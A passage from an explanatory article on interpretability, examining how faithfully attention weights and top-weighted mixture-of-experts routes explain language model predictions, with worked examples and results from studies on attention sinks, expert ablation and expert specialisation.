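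The same training worked much better on a smaller dataset about who helps or harms whom. For correct predictions, the average number of words to try fell from 8.46 to 2.02, and 100 annotated examples produced nearly all of the improvement. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the training worked better because the annotators' rationales were short, whereas the longer ones on MPQA included words the model didn't need. Attention can evidently be made faithful in some settings, but its faithfulness has to be measured in each one.

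### Hidden states that mix words

Attention weights apply to hidden states, and a hidden state may represent much more than the word at its position. Serrano and Smith tested how much this matters by changing how their models built the hidden states. Models that combined each word only with its near neighbours changed their predictions after fewer removals than recurrent models did, and models that used no context needed far fewer still. In the models without context, attention ranked the words about as well as gradients did, or better. Jain and Wallace also found higher correlations when words were processed separately, which fits this pattern.

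Transformers have no recurrent network, but every layer also mixes information between words. Suppose a head in an early layer copies information about "trophy" into the hidden state of "it", and a head in a later layer moves that information from "it" to the end of the sentence. The most-attended token in the later layer is "it", although the information came from "trophy". Tutek and Šnajder cite measurements showing that deeper layers of transformers retain less information about the original input word. Models trained to fill in masked words recover some of this information in their uppermost layers.

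For LSTMs, Tutek and Šnajder propose keeping each hidden state closer to its own word. They tried adding the word's original vector to the hidden state, penalising the distance between the two, and training the model to predict masked words as a side task. They report that this makes attention a more credible explanation. The same fix can't simply carry over to a large language model, because its attention layers are meant to mix information between tokens.

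### Weight multiplied by length

Kobayashi and colleagues studied transformers directly. They combined a head's value matrix and final matrix into a single transformation, so that for token $j$ with hidden state $x_j$, the head adds

$$\alpha_j f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O.$$

The matrices $W^V$ and $W^O$ and the vector $b^V$ are fixed after training. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the length $\|\alpha_j f(x_j)\|$ instead of the weight $\alpha_j$ alone. This is the contribution length discussed earlier, and it has the same limitation of not accounting for contributions that cancel out.

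They applied it to BERT, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT marks the end of each passage with a separator token, and earlier researchers had noticed that this token received remarkably large attention weights even though changing those weights barely affected the predictions. The new measure explained this. Across the model's 144 heads, the separator's weight and the length of its transformed vector had a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words. The separator's vector was usually short when its weight was large, so it added little to the sum even though it often had the largest weight.

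BERT also seems to reduce the influence of common words by giving them shorter vectors rather than lower attention weights, so an explanation based on weights would miss this effect. A word's frequency rank (higher for rarer words) had a correlation of 0.75 with the length of its transformed vector but only 0.06 with its attention weight.

Kobayashi and colleagues then tested a German-to-English translation model. For each English word, they picked the top German word by either weight or contribution length, and compared the pairs with alignments made by people. In the best layer, the alignment error rate was 29.8 by weight and 25.0 by length. Two standard alignment programs scored 28.4 and 21.0. The improvement from using length is useful but modest, since the weight-based score had a standard deviation of 3.7 across five training runs.

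Those scores also depend on pairing the top German word with the right English word. When the model has just read "a" and is about to produce "student", early layers attend to the German for "a" and later layers to the German for "student". In the early layer with the best scores, the top word matches the English word the model has just read. When Kobayashi and colleagues instead paired top words with the word about to be produced, the best error rates rose to 47.7 by weight and 41.4 by length. A reader who uses the most-attended source word to explain the next output word would therefore often pair the wrong words.

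### Attention sinks

Current language models often give a large share of attention to the first token of a text, whatever it is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the first token sometimes receives 20% to 50% of all attention, even when it only marks the beginning of the text. In attention heads where this happens, the top-route explanation for almost any input would be "the model attended to the start marker".

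The usual account begins with softmax. The weights have to sum to one, so a head can't give every token a weight near zero when it finds nothing relevant. It can get almost the same effect by putting most of the weight on a token with a very short value vector. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) sets out the reasoning. The length of a head's output can't exceed the weighted sum of the lengths of the value vectors:

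$$\Big\|\sum_j \alpha_j v_j\Big\| \le \sum_j \alpha_j \|v_j\|.$$

If most of the weight is on short vectors, the right-hand side is small, so the head barely changes the hidden state.

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that attending to the first token is useful because it stops the model from mixing information between tokens too much. The first token is a convenient choice, since every text has one. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) adds that in a model where tokens can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, the first token never receives information from any other.

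A sink's weight affects the head's output even when its value vector is small. Suppose the sink has a weight of 0.7 and a value vector of length 0.1, and the other tokens share a weight of 0.3 and have an average value vector of length 2. The sink contributes a length of 0.07 and the others contribute 0.6. If researchers remove the sink and rescale the remaining weights, as in Serrano and Smith's test, the others contribute 2.0. The head's output roughly triples, which makes the sink look important even though it supplied little of the original output. The output grows because the sink's weight had kept the other contributions small. Setting the sink's contribution to zero without rescaling would barely change the output, so the sink would look unimportant.

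Researchers have partly worked out how sinks form. According to *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025), the first attention layer distinguishes the first token from the rest, and a small number of neurons then give it an unusually long hidden state. Its value vector can still be short, because the head computes the value from the hidden state with a separate matrix. The hidden state's length may not be the whole cause of sinks. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) studies versions of GPT-2 without layer normalisation, the operation that rescales hidden states. In the ordinary medium-sized model, the length of the first token's hidden state jumps from about 500 to 3,600 in one early layer, while in the altered model it stays between about 300 and 500. Attention in the altered model may still favour the first token.

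Ignoring the first token won't remove every sink from an explanation. When a text repeats one word many times, the repeated tokens can also acquire long hidden states and attract a lot of attention. *BOS Summary* (2026) describes sinks in image models, where they appear on patches that carry little information. It also mentions a dissenting view, that the sink holds structured information about the whole input and affects the model's output rather than being inert. A short value vector makes a large effect less likely but doesn't rule it out, because later layers may be sensitive to a small change in a particular direction. It is therefore better to measure the top token's contribution before deciding whether to discard it, even when it looks like a sink.

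### For the answer or against it

Attention weights are never negative, so they can't distinguish evidence for an answer from evidence against it. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a restaurant review that mentions both "good service" and "horrible garbage". The model classes the review as negative. Attention highlights both phrases in the same way, although "good service" pushes the prediction towards positive.

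Liu and colleagues measured how often this happens by removing the input with the largest attention weight and checking whether the model's confidence in its answer rose. A rise meant that the input had been lowering that confidence. They averaged over three ways of removing an input because each can distort the result differently. The table shows how often each explanation got the direction of its top input's effect wrong.

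| Explanation | Yelp reviews | News topics | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Weight with the sign of its gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Weight multiplied by its gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

The text models were recurrent or convolutional, but the models for images included two transformers. In roughly three to four cases out of ten, "the model gave this answer because of the top input" was wrong because that input counted against the answer. Multiplying the weights by vector length doesn't help, because neither weights nor lengths can be negative. Liu and colleagues found that Kobayashi and colleagues' measure did about as badly as the plain weights.

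The apparent near-complete solution in the bottom row needs careful reading, because multiplying a weight by its gradient estimates how much confidence the model would lose if the weight fell to zero, which is very close to what the test measures. The method's top input can also differ from the one with the highest attention weight. The middle row is a better guide to what happens when people keep the most-attended word and only add a direction, which reduced errors in the text models by between a third and a half. Liu and colleagues also found that errors became more common as they added layers, so the problem may be worse in large language models than in these models.

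### Removing most of the connections

Another approach is to change the model so that each head attends to fewer tokens. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) did this to already trained models in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*. They added a binary gate to every connection between a query and a key. A closed gate sets that token's contribution to exactly zero. Further training minimised the number of open gates while keeping the model's prediction loss below a fixed target.

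GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, kept 0.22% of its attention connections, and the larger OLMo-7B kept 0.44%. The average GPT-2 head had fewer than one open connection per token, so for most tokens it moved no information. The gates act after softmax, so the remaining weights don't have to sum to one, and a head can do nothing without needing an attention sink. The loss targets were slightly higher, at 3.50 for GPT-2, up from 3.48, and 2.29 for OLMo, up from 2.25.

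Together, the other 99% of connections contributed to the original models' performance. Draye and colleagues say that keeping only each query's top few connections in a finished model, without retraining, breaks its performance. The extra training let the model reorganise to work without the rest. The result is therefore strong evidence of how few connections a retrained model needs, but weak evidence of which ones the original relied on. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, lists the need for this extra training as the method's main limitation.

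The retrained models are much easier to analyse. In one test, GPT-2 had to copy the next letter of a sequence it had already seen. Accounting for 90% of its preference for the correct letter took 61 attention heads in the original model and 9 in the sparse one. Across the tasks Draye and colleagues tried, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

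They also traced what information the heads moved, which attention weights can't show. They represented the model's internal state as a set of features, which are patterns that respond to something recognisable, such as words related to size. They then estimated how strongly one feature affects another, and how much of that effect disappears when a given head can no longer pass it on. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", they looked at how features for "large" raised the score of the answer "small". Accounting for 80% of that effect took more than 40 heads in the original GPT-2 but five in the sparse version, and all five moved information from the token "large" to the last token.

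An explanation that names "large" as the most-attended token is therefore right about where those five heads read from, but it leaves out part of why they read from there. Features for "opposite" had helped shape the keys at that position, so the word "opposite" affected how strongly the heads attended to "large", even though they weren't reading from "opposite".

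## Mixture-of-experts layers and the highest-weighted expert

Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open language model from Alibaba, runs eight experts per token in each of its 48 layers. The highest-weighted expert typically has about 42% of the weight, so a top-route explanation leaves out more than half of it. The other seven matter in practice, since models of this kind lose at least half of their measured ability on text when cut down to about one expert per token.

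### One token through a layer

After the attention step, the layer rescales the token's hidden state, and the router multiplies it by a matrix to get one score per expert. The $k$ experts with the highest scores run. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, say this describes most recent models, which differ mainly in details such as how they turn the scores into weights. For example, if four experts have scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and $k$ is 2, the experts with scores of 3 and 2 run.

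| Rule | Top expert | Second expert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax over all four, then select two | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.88 |
| Softmax over the selected two | 0.73 | 0.27 | 1 |
| Sigmoid of each selected score, divided by their sum | 0.52 | 0.48 | 1 |

Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2026) report in *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation* that the open models OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2 use the first rule. Qwen3 normalises the weights of the selected experts, which gives the same result as the second rule.

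Under the first rule, one minus the top weight overstates what a top-route explanation omits, because it includes the weight of experts that never ran. In the example it is 0.36, of which 0.12 belongs to those experts. Dividing the top weight by the total for the two experts that ran corrects this and gives 0.73, as in the second row. Unlike this rescaling, the sigmoid rule changes the two experts' relative shares, selecting the same experts from the same scores but weighting them almost equally.

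The layer then adds the weighted outputs to the hidden state. Some models also have shared experts, which run for every token whatever the router's scores. With $S_j$ for the shared experts, $E_i$ for the others, $g_i$ for their weights and $T$ for the selected set, the new hidden state is

$$h' = h + \sum_j S_j(h) + \sum_{i \in T} g_i\, E_i(h).$$

*DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a model with two shared experts and 64 routed ones, of which six run per token. The shared experts have no routing weight, so they can never be the top route, however much they contribute. In a smaller version with one shared expert, Dai and colleagues switched it off and ran an extra routed expert instead. The model's prediction loss rose from 1.808 to 2.414, which corresponds to an 83% rise in perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. For models like this,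 an explanation based on routing weights leaves out a part that the routed experts can't replace.

Even an expert that receives all the routing weight therefore produces only part of one layer's update, and none of what earlier layers stored in $h$.

### How many experts run

The highest-weighted of the $k$ selected experts has at least $1/k$ of their total weight. This minimum has fallen as designers have moved from a few large experts to many small ones and select more of them at a time.

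| Model | Experts per layer | Run per token | Smallest possible top share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 8 | 2 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeekMoE 16B | 64, plus 2 shared | 6, plus 2 shared | 0.17 |
| OLMoE | 64 | 8 | 0.125 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 0.125 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 128 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Kimi K2 | 384 | 8 | 0.125 |

The Switch Transformer (2021) ran a single expert per token, so naming the top expert identified all the expert computation for that token. Few current models work that way. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the settings for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. In *Don't Skip the Baseline* (2026), Steimle, Elsken and colleagues describe running eight experts out of 128 to 512 as typical. Google's Gemma 4 (technical report, July 2026) also runs eight.

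### How much weight the top expert has

The 42% figure comes from *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026), in which Athmaram, Rao and Ma needed a realistic weight for an experiment on forced routing. The other seven experts share 0.58, an average of about 0.08 each. The top expert therefore has about five times the average weight of the others, but less than half of the total. With these weights, the effective number of experts, calculated from the squared weights, is at most 4.5. Over 48 layers, the model uses 384 expert outputs to process one token, and a list of the top expert in each layer includes 48 of them.

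In *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models*, Lo, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied Mixtral, DeepSeekMoE and Grok-1, a large model from xAI that runs two of eight experts. In all three, the top expert tended to score well above the rest. The size of its lead varies with the layer and the text. In Grok-1, some relatively high scores appeared after the 30th of the 64 layers. Wang and colleagues found that the router's largest probability was lower when they shuffled or reversed the words of a passage. An average like 0.42 is therefore a rough guide to the weight at any particular layer and token, and an explanation should give the actual weight.

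### Weight and output length

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, point out that an expert selected to process a token may still output a vector near zero. They therefore rank experts' activity by the length of the vector each one contributes, as Kobayashi and colleagues did for attention.

Lo and colleagues checked whether the router tends to favour experts with long outputs. They ran each model normally and saved the output of every layer. Then they fed those saved states back in, one layer at a time, with all the experts switched on, so that they could also measure the experts the router had rejected. The three models gave three different answers:

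- In Mixtral, the two selected experts usually had the longest outputs. The match even held further down the list, with the third-highest score most likely to go to the expert with the third-longest output, and so on.
- In DeepSeekMoE, the few experts with the longest outputs were the most likely to get the highest scores. But the experts with the shortest outputs also got high scores more often than low ones.
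- In Grok-1, the relationship tended to be inverse.

The Mixtral and DeepSeekMoE results held on three further datasets of 84,000 to 266,000 tokens each. Lo and colleagues didn't repeat the Grok-1 test on those datasets, so its result is less well supported.

In Mixtral, the weight probably understates the top expert's contribution. If two experts have weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and output lengths of 1.5 and 1, their contributions have lengths of 0.9 and 0.4, so the top expert accounts for 69% of the combined length instead of 60%. In Grok-1, the weight may overstate the top expert's contribution. Mixtral may also be unusual. Its experts' parameters are much more alike than those of the other two models' experts, so Lo and colleagues suspect that its developers made the experts by copying one network from an earlier model.

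Some designs tie the two quantities together. *Coupling Experts and Routers in Mixture-of-Experts via an Auxiliary Loss* (2025) describes one that selects the experts with the strongest internal activations and another that trains the router to predict the length of each expert's output. In such models, the router's ranking should be a better guide to contribution.

The directions of the experts' outputs can also make the top expert's share of the total larger than its weight. For a short test input, Lo and colleagues found that most pairs of DeepSeekMoE experts had outputs with a cosine similarity near zero, meaning that they were almost at right angles. Suppose the same were true in Qwen3, with outputs of equal length, a top weight of 0.42 and the rest shared evenly among the other seven experts. Because the seven smaller contributions would be almost at right angles to one another, their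 sum would be only about half as long as the top expert's contribution. The top expert would supply 79% of the total, measured along the total's direction.

This is the best argument I can make from these measurements for naming the top expert, but it depends on two assumptions that nobody has checked in Qwen3.

 Even if both hold, the omitted contributions add up to a vector 46% as long as the total, which is far from negligible.

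### Running fewer experts

The direct test is to run a trained model with fewer experts. Steimle and colleagues did this with Qwen3-30B-A3B and Gemma 4, using two multiple-choice benchmarks, maths word problems (GSM8K) and programming tasks. Reducing the number of experts per token from eight to six lowered scores only slightly. With around one expert per token, the models lost 50% to 65% of their original scores on average.

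That average understates the damage, because guessing still earns points on multiple-choice questions. A model that falls from 60% to 25% on four-option questions has lost 58% of its score, but it is now doing no better than chance. Scores collapsed on tasks that require writing an answer. Qwen3's maths score dropped sharply with fewer than about two experts, and Gemma 4's was already poor with fewer than three. Formatting may explain part of this drop, since the maths test gives no credit for an answer in the wrong form. Still, with 2.5 experts or fewer, Gemma 4 did worse on average than a much smaller model from the same family that has no experts.

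Other studies also found that small cuts in the number of experts have little effect on accuracy. *SafeStart* (2026) cites work in which keeping about two thirds of the selected experts preserved 98.8% of accuracy on average. In *Ban&Pick* (2025), going from six experts to five left accuracy on one benchmark unchanged at 71.67%. The lowest-weighted experts are often dispensable, but the same isn't true of all the experts below the top one.

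Cheng and colleagues tested OLMoE with more and fewer experts than the eight it normally runs. MMLU is a set of four-option exam questions, so guessing scores about 25%.

| Experts per token | Perplexity | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55.66 | 36.3% |
| 4 | 15.28 | 48.8% |
| 8 | 10.89 | 53.9% |
| 16 | 10.75 | 53.1% |
| 32 | 12.69 | 48.7% |
| 64 | 34.44 | 34.7% |

Running all 64 experts (bottom row) removes nothing, yet it lowers MMLU accuracy slightly more than running only two. The model works best near the number of experts it used in training, so some of the accuracy loss at low $k$ probably comes from giving later layers unfamiliar hidden states, not only from losing the missing experts' contributions.

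Rescaling the selected experts' weights can also raise perplexity sharply. The figures in the table use OLMoE's own rule, under which the selected weights sum to less than one. When Cheng and colleagues rescaled them to sum to one, perplexity with two experts rose from 55.66 to 105,420, because the experts' outputs became far too large relative to the hidden state. In a related test on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, they disabled half the experts in each layer. Perplexity was 17 when the remaining experts kept their original weights and about 259,000 when those weights were rescaled to sum to one.

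Qwen3 normally rescales the weights of the experts it runs so that they sum to 1. Running only one expert therefore raises its weight from about 0.42 to 1 and multiplies its contribution by about 2.4. *ESEA* (2026), which studies this kind of rescaling in diffusion models, shows that it amounts to using the kept experts as substitutes for the dropped ones. The error is small if their outputs are similar and large if they aren't. A test with one expert therefore both removes the other seven and substitutes the top expert for them.

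### Models that train with fewer experts

A model can still work with one expert per token if it is trained that way, as the Switch Transformer was. Dai and colleagues trained a version of their small model from scratch with three routed experts per token instead of seven, and it still outperformed GShard, an older design that used twice as many expert parameters per token. When a model trains with fewer experts per token, each expert learns to contribute more to the layer's output.

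The heavy losses at one expert all come from models trained with a fixed, larger number of experts. A model trained with a varying number would give a fairer test, because running one expert wouldn't depart from its training. Cheng and colleagues mention two such designs, Elastic MoE and Matryoshka MoE, but according to Steimle and colleagues, the major open model families haven't adopted methods that vary the number during training.

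Image tokens are a partial exception. Steimle and colleagues also tested Qwen3-VL, a related model that takes images as well as text, on six benchmarks of questions about charts, documents and photographs. They kept all eight experts for text tokens and varied the number only for image tokens. Scores fell by about 4% with one expert per image token and by 19% with none. The top expert therefore accounts for most of what the routed experts contribute here, and a top-route explanation would be reasonable. The 4% loss alone would not show this, because the model might have done just as well with no experts for image tokens.

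### The claim that one expert is enough

Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Lens*, reach the opposite conclusion for text, that the top expert closely approximates the full set. In DeepSeekMoE, they compared the hidden state after adding only the top expert's output with the state after adding all six experts' outputs. The cosine similarity was as high as 0.95 in some layers, and they report that perplexity rose by only 5% with a single expert.

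The cosine similarity is weak evidence for this, because both vectors include the same hidden state from before the experts ran. Suppose the hidden state has length 10, and the two expert contributions each have length 3 and are at right angles to it and to each other. The cosine similarity of the two contributions is then 0, but that of the two sums is still 0.92. Comparing the expert outputs without the hidden state would have been a much better test.

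Chaudhari and colleagues' perplexity result is harder to dismiss, and it suggests that models with shared experts depend less on their lower-ranked routed experts. But DeepSeekMoE has two shared experts that run for every token, so "a single expert" presumably means three, and the shared ones may supply much of what the missing experts would have. Ability can also fall substantially when perplexity rises only a little. *What We Keep of What We Forget* (2026) reports that routing tokens away from one particular expert in DeepSeek-V2-Lite raised perplexity only from 9.45 to 9.76, or about 3%, but lowered accuracy over nine tasks by 5.2 points, compared with removing a random expert from the same layer. Scores on tasks like GSM8K, where Steimle and colleagues saw the worst failures, would make Chaudhari and colleagues' result more convincing.

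### Removing the top-ranked experts

Keeping only the top expert tests whether it is sufficient. Dai and colleagues instead removed the top experts from their small DeepSeekMoE model, which has one shared expert and runs seven of 63 routed ones. For each token, they blocked a fraction of the experts with the highest routing probabilities and had the router select seven from the rest. They did the same to a GShard model that runs two of 16 experts and had the same loss before the test. DeepSeekMoE's loss rose more, and they concluded that its experts are less redundant, since the lower-ranked ones were worse replacements for those blocked.

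That is good evidence that the router's choice matters in DeepSeekMoE, but it doesn't test the single top expert. Blocking a sixteenth of the experts removes about four of the seven that would have run in DeepSeekMoE, and one of the two in GShard. Wang and colleagues note that developers use tests like this mainly to check that experts haven't all learned the same thing. High sensitivity means the experts aren't interchangeable, but it reveals little about what they do.

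Removing specific experts shows how uneven their importance can be. In *What We Keep of What We Forget*, routing tokens away from two of DeepSeek-V2-Lite's 1,664 routed experts lowered accuracy by 8.9 points compared with removing two random experts from the same layers. A similar search in OLMoE found one expert, and removing it lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers found these experts by looking for extremely large activations, not high routing weights, so ranking experts by weight might not have singled them out.

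### Why failure with one expert doesn't explain the others

When Qwen3 fails with one expert per token, the failure shows that the other seven mattered as a group, but not which of them mattered. If any of the seven could supply a correction that a token needs, removing one would change nothing, but removing all seven would ruin the answer. If only the fifth-ranked expert could supply it, running the top expert alone would fail in the same way, even though the other six were irrelevant. Telling these cases apart requires removing experts one at a time, and ideally in combinations too.

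The test also changes every layer at once. In Qwen3 it drops 336 expert outputs per token, and errors in early layers alter what later routers and experts receive. Changing one layer can have a much smaller effect. In models including Qwen3-30B-A3B, *UniPool* (2026) replaced the router's choice with a random one, one layer at a time, in the deeper half of the model. Averaged over those layers, accuracy barely changed. *UniPool* takes this as a sign that experts within a deep layer differ only weakly. The hidden state may instead already carry most of what the model needs by then, so that one bad update does little harm. Either way, a deep layer's top expert can have a large weight for a token and still make little difference to the answer.

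## What individual experts specialise in

Knowing that a token went to expert 17 explains something only if we also know what expert 17 does. Researchers have suggested that an expert might handle a broad subject such as biology, a type of word, a narrow task such as closing brackets, or several things with no obvious connection. Each suggestion has some evidence behind it, partly because the studies measure different things.

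### Choosing a measure

Suppose a layer runs three experts per token and processes ten tokens of a chemistry text. For the first four tokens, expert A has a weight of 0.42, C has 0.38 and B has 0.20. For the next three, C has 0.60, and B and D have 0.20 each. For the last three, D has 0.50, E has 0.30 and B has 0.20. D's output vectors have length 3, and all the other experts' have length 1.

| Expert | Times ranked first | Times selected | Average weight | Average contribution |
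|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| C | 3 | 7 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| D | 3 | 6 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| E | 0 | 3 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

A different expert scores highest in each column. A ranks first most often but doesn't run for six of the ten tokens, while B runs for all ten but never ranks first. C has the most weight, and D adds the most to the output. Two researchers could therefore name different "chemistry experts" from the same records.

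Having the highest value in a column doesn't make an expert a specialist either, since B may also run for every token of every other text. Specialisation depends on how an expert's share for one kind of input compares with its share for the rest. Even an expert selected far more often for one kind of input may mostly process other kinds. Suppose the router selects an expert for 50% of chemistry tokens and 10% of all others, and 1% of the text is chemistry. Chemistry then makes up only about 5% of the expert's tokens. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) make the same point in *RouterInterp* about experts that run often for Spanish text, which may be only a small fraction of what those experts process.

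### Subjects or words

Most evidence for subject experts comes from counting how often the router selects each expert on labelled collections, such as code from GitHub and academic papers from arXiv. OLMoE's developers found clear differences between subjects this way. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026) adds evidence from models that also take images. Its method labels experts by having a language model judge whether the vocabulary tokens linked to each expert belong to a given subject. Experts with medical labels then ran more often on medical datasets, and experts for mathematics and remote sensing showed the same pattern. This is better evidence than counts alone because the labels were assigned without using any test data.

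Other developers found that the choice of expert depended more on words than on topic. Jiang and colleagues saw no obvious pattern by topic in Mixtral, and the developers of OpenMoE, an open model from 2024, reported that their router chose experts mostly by the token itself, regardless of context. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick doubt that either result generalises. They suspect that OpenMoE had too little training, and that Mixtral shows little specialisation because its experts began as copies of one network, as Lo and colleagues also suspected.

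They put the word "apple" into an everyday text and a programming text and compared which experts gpt-oss-20b ran. The two sets of experts overlapped heavily in the first layer and less in later layers. A six-token sentence placed in everyday and medical contexts gave a similar result. These are only two examples, but they fit the way a hidden state mostly represents the word itself at first and includes more of the context later. Both accounts may therefore be right about the same model at different depths.

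Counting by subject has other problems. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAE Interprets MoE* that the label applies to a whole document, so every word of a maths problem told as a story counts as mathematics. A handful of subjects is also too coarse to describe 64 or 128 experts. Lasy and colleagues found that each part of a large text collection made up roughly the same share of experts' tokens as of the whole collection. This can happen even when an expert strongly prefers a rare subject, as in the chemistry example.

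### Narrow tasks

Herbst and colleagues think both accounts miss the right level of detail. They labelled every expert in eight layers of OLMoE and three each of Qwen3-30B-A3B and ERNIE-4.5. For each expert, they picked the 20 passages containing its largest contributions, measured by gate weight times output length, and worked out which words the expert's output made more likely at those points. They then used a language model to describe the expert's role in one sentence, based on the passages.

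Some labels are narrow. One OLMoE expert closes brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting formulas, and another completes chemical names ending in "-amine" or "-ase". A Qwen3 expert responds to the administrative geography of Iran. Other labels describe something closer to a subject, such as patents and legal citations.

To test a label, a second model read ten passages in which the expert had been active and ten in which other experts from the same layer had been active. It then picked the passages that fitted the label. Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8, and Qwen3's often exceeded 0.9. F1 combines precision (the share of picked passages in which the expert had been active) with recall (the share of the expert's ten passages that the model picked).

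Herbst and colleagues also tested whether labels could predict an expert's behaviour on new sentences. For ten random experts in each of three OLMoE layers, a model wrote 20 sentences from the label alone, and the researchers checked them by hand. Each sentence has a trigger word, where the expert should run, and a target word that the expert should make more likely. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", "the" is the trigger and "room" is the target. The researchers then ranked every expert in the layer by how much its output directly raised the target's score.

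In most cases, the expert came first or in the top eight. The top eight is easy to reach, because OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, so any expert that ran and raised the target's score at all would be in it. On sentences written for other experts, the expert didn't run in 80% of cases. This is weak evidence on its own, since any given expert in a balanced layer is inactive for 87.5% of tokens. By contrast, the expert ran consistently on the matching sentences, so the labels do help predict when these experts run. They don't show that the model needed the expert to produce "room", because nobody removed the expert to test this.

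Herbst and colleagues also measure specialisation without relying on written labels. They group the model's vocabulary into clusters of similar words, from 10 broad clusters to 5,000 fine ones. They then compare the mix of clusters among the words an expert promotes with the average mix for its layer. The score, a Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the two mixes are the same and 1 if they have nothing in common. In OLMoE's late layers, the fine clusters gave much higher scores than the broad ones. They take this as evidence that the experts there perform narrow tasks.

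That result is evidence against experts specialising in broad subjects, but it can't distinguish an expert with one narrow task from an expert with several unrelated ones. Suppose a layer's words are split equally among four fine clusters, where genes and cells make up biology, and loops and variables make up programming. An expert that promotes only words about genes and loops, in equal amounts, has the same mix of biology and programming as the layer, so its broad score is 0, although its fine score is 0.31.

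### Bundles of unrelated features

Lasy and colleagues argue that such mixed experts are the norm. Text contains far more fine-grained topics than a layer has experts, so each expert has to take several. They think each expert's topics are mostly unrelated, for two reasons. First, topics that rarely appear together can share an expert without interfering much. Second, load balancing pushes tokens from one topic onto different experts if each training batch covers only a few topics. The second reason seems weaker for OLMoE, whose batches of four million tokens must cover many topics, unless the balancing worked on smaller parts of each batch.

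To test the idea, they used sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that represent a hidden state as a few active features from a large dictionary. Ideally, these features are recognisable. For each expert, they found the 20 features that best predicted whether the router would select it. A language model described each feature, and an algorithm grouped the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters.

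An expert's 20 features fell into an average of 10.8 clusters in OLMoE's layer 15 and 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b. If each feature had landed in one of 50 equal clusters at random, the expected number would be

$$50\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right) \approx 16.6.$$

Lasy and colleagues say that an expert with a single subject should have all its features in one cluster. That prediction is too strict, because a subject like medicine would probably take up several of the 50 clusters. They also assign each feature to at most one expert, so if two experts both handled code, neither would be assigned all its code features. The result is good evidence against experts that specialise in one narrow topic, but weaker evidence against experts that specialise in a broad subject.

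The number of clusters also does not show how evenly the features are spread among them. An expert with ten features in one cluster and ten others each in their own has 11 clusters, and so does an expert with nine pairs and two single features. The effective number of clusters, calculated from squared shares as for routing weights, is about 3.6 for the first expert and 10.5 for the second. A label naming the largest cluster would describe the first expert fairly well but the second hardly at all.

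Lasy and colleagues then used 45 features per expert to write explanations that can list several unrelated roles. One expert's explanation covered both C preprocessor directives (instructions in computer code) and herbs and spices. A scoring model used each explanation to decide which passages contained tokens that the router had sent to that expert. The table gives average F1 scores, and its first row shows the score when the model always answers "yes".

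| Basis for predicting when an expert runs | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| The expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Explanation by Herbst and colleagues' method | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| RouterInterp explanation | 0.49 | 0.60 |

RouterInterp is clearly the best of these, but its explanations are still far from complete. For gpt-oss-20b, more than half of the passages the scorer picked were wrong.

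### How both results can hold

Herbst and colleagues' method scored above 0.8 in their own test and below 0.4 in Lasy and colleagues' test. Part of the drop comes from the different proportions of positive and negative passages. Herbst and colleagues used equal numbers of each, while Lasy and colleagues used 15 positive and 85 negative passages. If a label leads the scorer to accept 80% of the positives and 20% of the negatives, its F1 score is 0.80 in the balanced test and 0.55 in the other, although the label is equally good in both. Always answering "yes" would score 0.67 in the balanced test.

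The positive passages differed too. Herbst and colleagues took theirs from the expert's peaks of activity, whereas Lasy and colleagues used any passage that contained a token sent to the expert. An expert could contribute most when closing LaTeX brackets but also run, contributing less, on dozens of other kinds of token. "Closes LaTeX brackets" would then describe its peaks accurately but most of its tokens poorly. For 19% of OLMoE's experts, the peak-based explanation was so narrow that it scored exactly zero in the harder test.

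The harder test is more relevant to a top-expert explanation, because someone asking about a particular token usually has an ordinary token in mind, not one of the expert's 20 most extreme. The narrow label may still be right for that token, but it needs checking against the size of the expert's contribution to it.

### What experts add to the output

Lasy and colleagues studied what makes the router choose an expert. Zhuo and colleagues looked instead at what each expert adds, using layers 4, 30 and 46 of Qwen3-30B-A3B. They trained a sparse autoencoder with about a million features on the summed output of each layer. An active feature's value is a constant plus a weighted sum of how far each expert's output points in the feature's direction. With $r_i$ for that direction, $b_i$ for the constant, $g_j$ for the gate weights and $T$ for the selected experts,

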